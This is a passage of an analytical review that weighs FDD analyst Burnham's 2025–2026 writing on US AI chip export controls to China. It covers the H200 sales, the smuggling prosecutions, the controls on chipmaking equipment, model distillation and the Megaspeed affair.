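Burnham responded on 10 December with FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). He wrote that the H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the H20 and far superior to Chinese chips, and that the deal would "further enhance China's growing military". He considered the H20 sales a mistake and the H200 sales "an even graver error". He also feared the precedent, since Beijing could now expect export controls to be negotiable. Federal prosecutors had just announced arrests over the alleged smuggling of H200s to China. Burnham wanted Washington to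 prioritize sales to allies and give BIS more capacity to investigate violations.

The figure of six is roughly right for calculation speed, which matters most in training. The two chips are much closer in how fast they read from memory, which often limits how fast a trained model can answer users. The H200 was therefore a much bigger gain for Chinese companies that wanted to train models than for those that only wanted to run them.

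Thirteen days later, Burnham (2025) gave a different impression in *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength*, an article for The National Interest. He opened by saying that China "doesn't even want" the chips and that the deal would probably not have "a fundamental impact on China's computing power". He thought the deal's importance was political, because it showed that China had become a peer of the United States and could win concessions without openly using its power. In his view, Washington had given up a winning position for fear of a trade dispute. Sam Bresnick (2026) later explained the policy in a similar way in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, writing that China's controls on rare earths had spooked Washington into a technology détente.

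Both of Burnham's claims can be true, because an army needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry. A few thousand H200s could help the PLA with a weapons programme while barely changing China's total computing power. But Burnham did not draw this distinction in the brief or in the opening of the article, and the two would give a reader opposite ideas of how much the chips matter.

The claim about computing power also depends on how many chips China buys. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that, without limits, China would probably buy more than 2 million H200-class chips in a year. That would cut the American lead in installed AI computing power from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. If China bought only a couple of hundred thousand, the United States would probably keep a large lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip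 Deficit* similarly warns that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. Burnham's later claim therefore holds only if sales stay small. He had some reason to expect this, having noted on 10 December that Beijing would reportedly limit purchases.

It is less clear that China did not want the chips. Beijing was discouraging purchases, but ITIF reported strong demand among Chinese companies. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate inside China over whether to buy the H200 to speed up AI development or reject it in favour of domestic chips. Burnham's phrase fits the government's policy better than the companies' wishes. After H200 deliveries were confirmed in July 2026, he again warned that even limited sales were a serious risk, a position much closer to the brief than to the article.

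### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmakers?

ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from December 2025, directly challenges Burnham's position. ITIF argued that a ban removes Nvidia from the Chinese market and hands its customers to Huawei and other local firms, giving them more money and more reason to improve, while sales would pay for American research. It also noted that the H200 belonged to a 2022 generation of chips that Nvidia had since replaced. ITIF opposed the 25 per cent fee because it would take money from the companies ITIF wanted to strengthen.

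ITIF also thought that China did not need the H200 to compete, because it already had about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing power, which was more than it could use. Burnham wrote something similar on 23 December but drew the opposite conclusion about the sale. ITIF's view is also hard to reconcile with its own report of strong Chinese demand for the chip.

Burnham had already answered this in the November brief, arguing that the American controls did not cause China's drive for self-reliance because China had spent billions of dollars on a domestic chip industry since 2014, years before the controls. FDD had made the same case at greater length in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), citing the Made in China 2025 plan and a series of five-year plans.

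This is a good reply to the claim that the controls started the drive, but ITIF claimed that they speed it up. A policy that began in 2014 can still move faster once Chinese companies lose their preferred supplier. Burnham and Kershner wrote in July that the push for domestic chips had "only gained momentum" in recent years, the same years in which Washington tightened the controls. A stronger reply is that faster progress has not closed the gap. CFR estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025 and only 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

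ITIF's best argument is that Chinese developers who leave CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, may never come back. Most AI developers write for CUDA, and moving to Huawei's alternative is slow and costly. FDD replied that Beijing would not allow a lasting dependence on American technology, whatever Washington sold. The November ban supports this for state-funded data centres, but it is weaker evidence about private companies, the most likely buyers of the H200.

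## Writing on smuggling and enforcement in 2026

Legal H200 sales did not end the illegal trade in AI chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged six men in two smuggling cases, and Burnham turned from writing about which chips Washington should let China buy to writing about how well Washington enforced its limits. He had addressed a related subject in a brief that FDD dates to January 21, on possible Chinese use of American supercomputers for military research.

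### The March indictments

On 19 March, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against three men connected to Super Micro Computer, an American maker of servers for AI data centres. One had co-founded the company, which the indictment does not name. Prosecutors alleged that the three had conspired to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. Burnham described the case the next day in FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The accused allegedly sent the servers to Taiwan and Southeast Asia first, and used dummy servers and false serial numbers to get past inspections. About a week later, prosecutors charged three more men with conspiring to send chips to China through contacts in Thailand.

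Burnham compared the Super Micro case with two from late 2025. One involved a Florida front company that allegedly received $4 million from Chinese firms, and the other involved a Houston-based ring accused of exporting $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. His later description of the Houston arrests matches the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which reports two businessmen in custody. The department also announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and that the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Burnham did not mention the guilty pleas, although they are stronger evidence of smuggling than an indictment.

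### The CyberScoop article

Burnham made his fullest argument about smuggling in April, in the CyberScoop article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. He opened with Jensen Huang's 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and contrasted it with the new charges. He also quoted Huang as dismissing reports of smuggling as "tall tales". His March brief had more accurately attributed that phrase to Nvidia, since a company spokesperson used it in a dispute with Anthropic.

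Burnham attributed chip smuggling to high profits, because Chinese companies want better chips than they can buy at home, and to new data centres across Southeast Asia, which give smugglers somewhere to send the hardware. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) cites China experts who similarly reasoned that Beijing would not need large smuggling operations if it had comparable technology. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Burnham's claim in December 2025 that China did not want the H200.

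Burnham argued that export controls stop chips from leaving the United States but do not stop Chinese firms from buying them inside it. Prosecutors therefore tend to charge smugglers with evading customs, not with obtaining the chips. This is broadly right, though American law already forbids selling a chip to someone the seller knows will export it illegally. The Florida front company illustrates the gap better than the Super Micro case, in which the accused worked with an American server maker and allegedly moved the goods through its office in Taiwan. That would be an illegal export, which the controls already covered.

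Burnham proposed that Congress require sellers to check their customers more closely before a sale, so that enforcement begins at "the factory floor rather than the airport gate". He also called for the government to fund more enforcement staff. He wanted the FBI and the Commerce Department to keep pursuing smugglers whatever happens in diplomacy, and not to drop prosecutions to win trade concessions at Trump's planned meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing.

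Customer checks would help most against front companies and much less against people inside the seller, who could approve a false customer themselves. Prosecutors alleged roughly this in the Super Micro case. The Chip Security Act takes another approach, which is to verify where a chip is after the sale. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, predicts that industry will resist the bill because building location checks into chips is costly and complex.

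Burnham argued that enforcement was underfunded by comparing the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case with the $122 million that Washington spent on policing export controls in 2025. The comparison gives a sense of how large the trade is relative to the agencies that police it, but the first figure is the alleged value of goods shipped over two years, while the second is one year's spending. Congress cannot use their ratio, about twenty to one, to work out how much smuggling another million dollars would prevent. The case also does not prove that enforcement failed for lack of money, since investigators did eventually find the alleged scheme.

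The financial return on enforcement is a better argument for a larger budget. Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal shipments of chip technology to China. That is more than three times the budget Burnham cited, although a few large settlements can make up most of such a total and the money does not necessarily go back to BIS.

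His "tip of the iceberg" remark also has some support. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on ChinaTechNews. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The group's evidence includes interviews, sales contracts and photographs of chips on sale in China, and some chips probably appear in it twice, once when they left the legal supply chain and again at resale. So the estimate is rough, but even half that number would far exceed the $2.5 billion case.

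### Chipmaking equipment

China would have less need for smuggling if it could make good chips itself, and two of Burnham's April briefs are about preventing it from doing so. The MATCH Act, introduced on 2 April, would ban sales to China of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion with the MATCH Act* explains that the law itself would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, so the Commerce Department could not quietly relax the ban.

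Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar controls. After that, Washington could apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. This would mainly affect the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make equipment that Chinese factories need.

Burnham supported tighter controls in FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), published the day after FDD Action endorsed the bill. He called chipmaking technology the last major hurdle for China's AI industry and reported that the largest Chinese data centre built with domestic chips held only 9,000 of them, about 1 per cent of the size of the largest American one. He added that the disadvantage of using weaker chips grew as models needed more computing power. He wanted Washington to choose "cooperation over coercion"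 with its allies and use unilateral controls only as a last resort. He also recommended joint work on cybersecurity, because China could steal designs it could not buy.

Less than four weeks later, he sounded readier to apply pressure. The Commerce Department had sent letters ordering the American equipment makers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to stop selling to several facilities owned by Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Reuters had reported in March that Hua Hong could now make 7-nanometre chips, which are advanced by Chinese standards. In FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), Burnham backed the order but conceded that Washington "cannot fully prevent" China from building up its chip factories. He advised working with Tokyo and Amsterdam, but raised the possibility of using the Foreign Direct Product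 Rule against their companies.

Burnham's two briefs seem to differ on whether the Dutch company ASML, the main supplier of lithography machines, still services its machines in China. In the first, he wrote that ASML had serviced its high-end machines there until April 2024, which suggests that the work had stopped. In the second, he listed ASML's servicing as a weakness in the current controls. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) supports the second account, describing continued servicing of installed equipment as a gap, along with allied sales of older machines that can still produce AI chips. If servicing has continued, an American ban alone would mostly hurt American suppliers, and the case for pressing the allies is stronger than Burnham made it in his first brief.

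### Copied models and government purchases

China can also narrow the gap without new chips. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese attempts to distill their models. Burnham welcomed the plan in FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), but thought antitrust law would hinder it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, but they excluded information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Companies investigating distillation might have to exchange a lot of user data, which could fall under that exclusion.

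He asked the two agencies for a new opinion covering distillation and asked Congress to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to AI companies. He also wanted faster progress on a federal centre for sharing information about AI threats, which the administration had proposed in July 2025 but still had no timetable for. These modest, practical proposals don't depend on proving who was behind each attack. Later that month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a more punitive bill, which would identify foreign actors who extract key features of closed American models and punish them, including with sanctions, Broadband Breakfast reported. China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless.

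Burnham and Montgomery's comment on federal purchases is more about ordinary chips than AI chips. Starting on 23 December 2027, a 2022 law will bar federal agencies from buying certain products and services that contain semiconductors from three Chinese companies: Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. In February 2026, the FAR Council (2026), which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed a rule to carry out part of the ban.

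In their response, which FDD (2026) published in April, Burnham and Montgomery asked the council to extend the ban to commercial products and services, starting with those most vulnerable to tampering. Bidders would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their electronics contained the banned chips and document the inquiry. A company would be protected from civil liability if it reported a banned chip in another firm's product, or if it properly checked its own products but missed one.

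The protection is sensible because a contractor who fears punishment has good reason not to look. But the definition of "reasonable" is very important, because a contractor could make a weak inquiry, find nothing and still claim protection. The comment's evidence is strongest on the companies' military customers and on the risk of dependence, where it cites a forecast that Chinese firms will make nearly 40 per cent of the world's basic chips within a decade. Its evidence on hidden backdoors is limited to official warnings that they may exist, and it gives no example of one in a chip from the three companies.

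### The guidance of 31 May

The March brief covered Chinese companies inside the United States, and on 2 June Burnham wrote about their subsidiaries elsewhere. Two days earlier, BIS had issued guidance that selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China required a licence. Under the guidance, companies already using chips bought without a licence could continue to use them until further notice.

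Burnham argued in FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that this exposed a gap of more than a year. By his account, the AI Diffusion Rule had imposed the licence requirement, and when the administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it did not say whether the requirement still applied. American companies could then sell chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. He did not know how many they had sold but pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia.

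The title goes further than the guidance. Burnham himself writes that BIS restated the requirement and let existing chips stay in use. That implies some buyers had obtained chips without licences, but the admission of failure is his inference. Others described the document more neutrally. The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands* describes the loophole with equal alarm but calls the guidance a clarification. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), thanked the head of BIS for clarifying "worldwide licensing requirements" for buyers from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

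Burnham also called the sales both a "loophole" and "illicit", but the terms differ on whether the sales were legal. They were legal, and the result of a policy mistake by Washington, if the licence requirement had lapsed; otherwise they were violations, and BIS had failed to enforce its rules. There is some support for calling them violations, because BIS first required licences for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China in October 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule existed. But companies could reasonably have been confused, and prosecutors would find it hard to punish a sale under a rule whose status BIS had left unclear.

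The brief's military claim is its least certain part. Burnham cited a New York Times report that PLA units working on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games had tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips. He then wrote that there was "clear evidence" that firms tied to China's defence industry had gained far more computing power than they could have bought at home. The Times report is evidence that the PLA wanted the chips and in some cases bought them, but it does not connect those purchases to foreign subsidiaries.

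He asked BIS to start withdrawing Chinese companies' access to chips they had bought unlawfully and asked Congress to investigate the scale of the sales. He also criticised the guidance for not requiring new checks by chipmakers. In August, Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that a related rule, which requires chipmakers to check whom they are producing advanced chips for, remained in effect.

### The H200 deliveries

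The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips replaced presumed refusal of licences with case-by-case review by BIS. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), exporters had to certify details of each sale, including who would use the chips remotely from countries of concern. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to Congress that Chinese buyers had received some H200s. He described "very few shipments" compared with the licences granted and said BIS had screened the buyers, required them to accept inspections and refused some orders.

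Burnham responded two days later in FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026). He noted that Kessler had not explained the screening, said whether any inspection had taken place or ruled out more sales. Beijing had reportedly allowed Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance to buy H200s, and the Pentagon had listed Alibaba as a Chinese military company in June. Burnham thought even small shipments could help the PLA directly. He also argued, as he had against the H20 sales, that American chips would ease China's shortage while its own chipmakers caught up.

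Easing that shortage would take many chips, and Burnham had no figure for deliveries. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* cites licence records, released in November, that show approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, so the records do not contradict Kessler. But if the companies took all of them, the sales would no longer be "limited".

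The same commentary offers some support for Burnham's doubts about screening. It cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company with an empty registered address and links to a sanctioned investment fund.

### Can controls on hardware work alone?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment from Wired-Gov dated 30 April, mainly argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. Burnham never answered the piece directly, but he conceded much of its point in his April briefs. He accepted that Washington could not fully stop China's chip factories, treated distillation as a separate threat and asked for cybersecurity and research security alongside the controls.

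Burnham argues that the controls make Chinese AI slower and more expensive to develop. The high cost of joining weaker chips and the demand for smuggled ones both support this. In a letter urging Congress to strengthen the controls, the Foundation for American Innovation cited reports that a Chinese developer had trained the model Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the reports are right, American chips still offered enough of an advantage to be worth the risk, but the controls failed to prevent their use in training a leading Chinese model.

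Burnham did not estimate how much time the controls had gained the United States or how much distillation reduced their effect. Without these estimates, a reader can accept that the controls slow China down and still doubt that the delay is worth the lost sales and strain on allies.

### After July

Searches found no chip article by Burnham after 16 July, although the largest dispute yet over diversion arose that autumn. It concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had handled at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia shipments, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*. The Justice Department is investigating whether the chips reached China. If they did, the case could be about three times the size of the Super Micro case.

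In November, news reports alleged that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Huang. Nvidia's board dismissed Huang and reinstated him 11 days later, after what it called input from "senior levels of the United States government". In testimony prepared for Congress, Huang said he did not believe that Megaspeed's chief executive was a spy or that he had ever given her sensitive information. The FDD China Program page lists an opinion article and a podcast on the affair, but it is unclear whether Burnham contributed to either. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, urged Washington to base its response on evidence.

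The affair strengthened the case for the measures Burnham had supported. Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms and that members of both parties had called for tighter limits on chip sales. The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but the analyst Chris McGuire argued that the listing had "ZERO effect" because the department had left out the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026), ITIF's Daniel Castro opposed sweeping new restrictions on the same grounds as ITIF's earlier case against a ban. He preferred targeted enforcement, which is close to what Burnham had asked for in April, though Burnham also wanted broader controls.

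A November rule from BIS partly provides the customer checks Burnham wanted by requiring exporters to get a licence before shipping top chips to overseas data centres that serve large Chinese clients. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows about those clients, and it does not cover renting computing power. The Remote Access Security Act, which FDD Action supports, would let the Commerce Department license such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

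The MATCH Act had not become law by then either. Its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, submitted an amendment on semiconductor controls to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. Speaker Mike Johnson backed tighter limits on hardware exports in November, and supporters of new controls had a few weeks left to get them into the annual defence bill.
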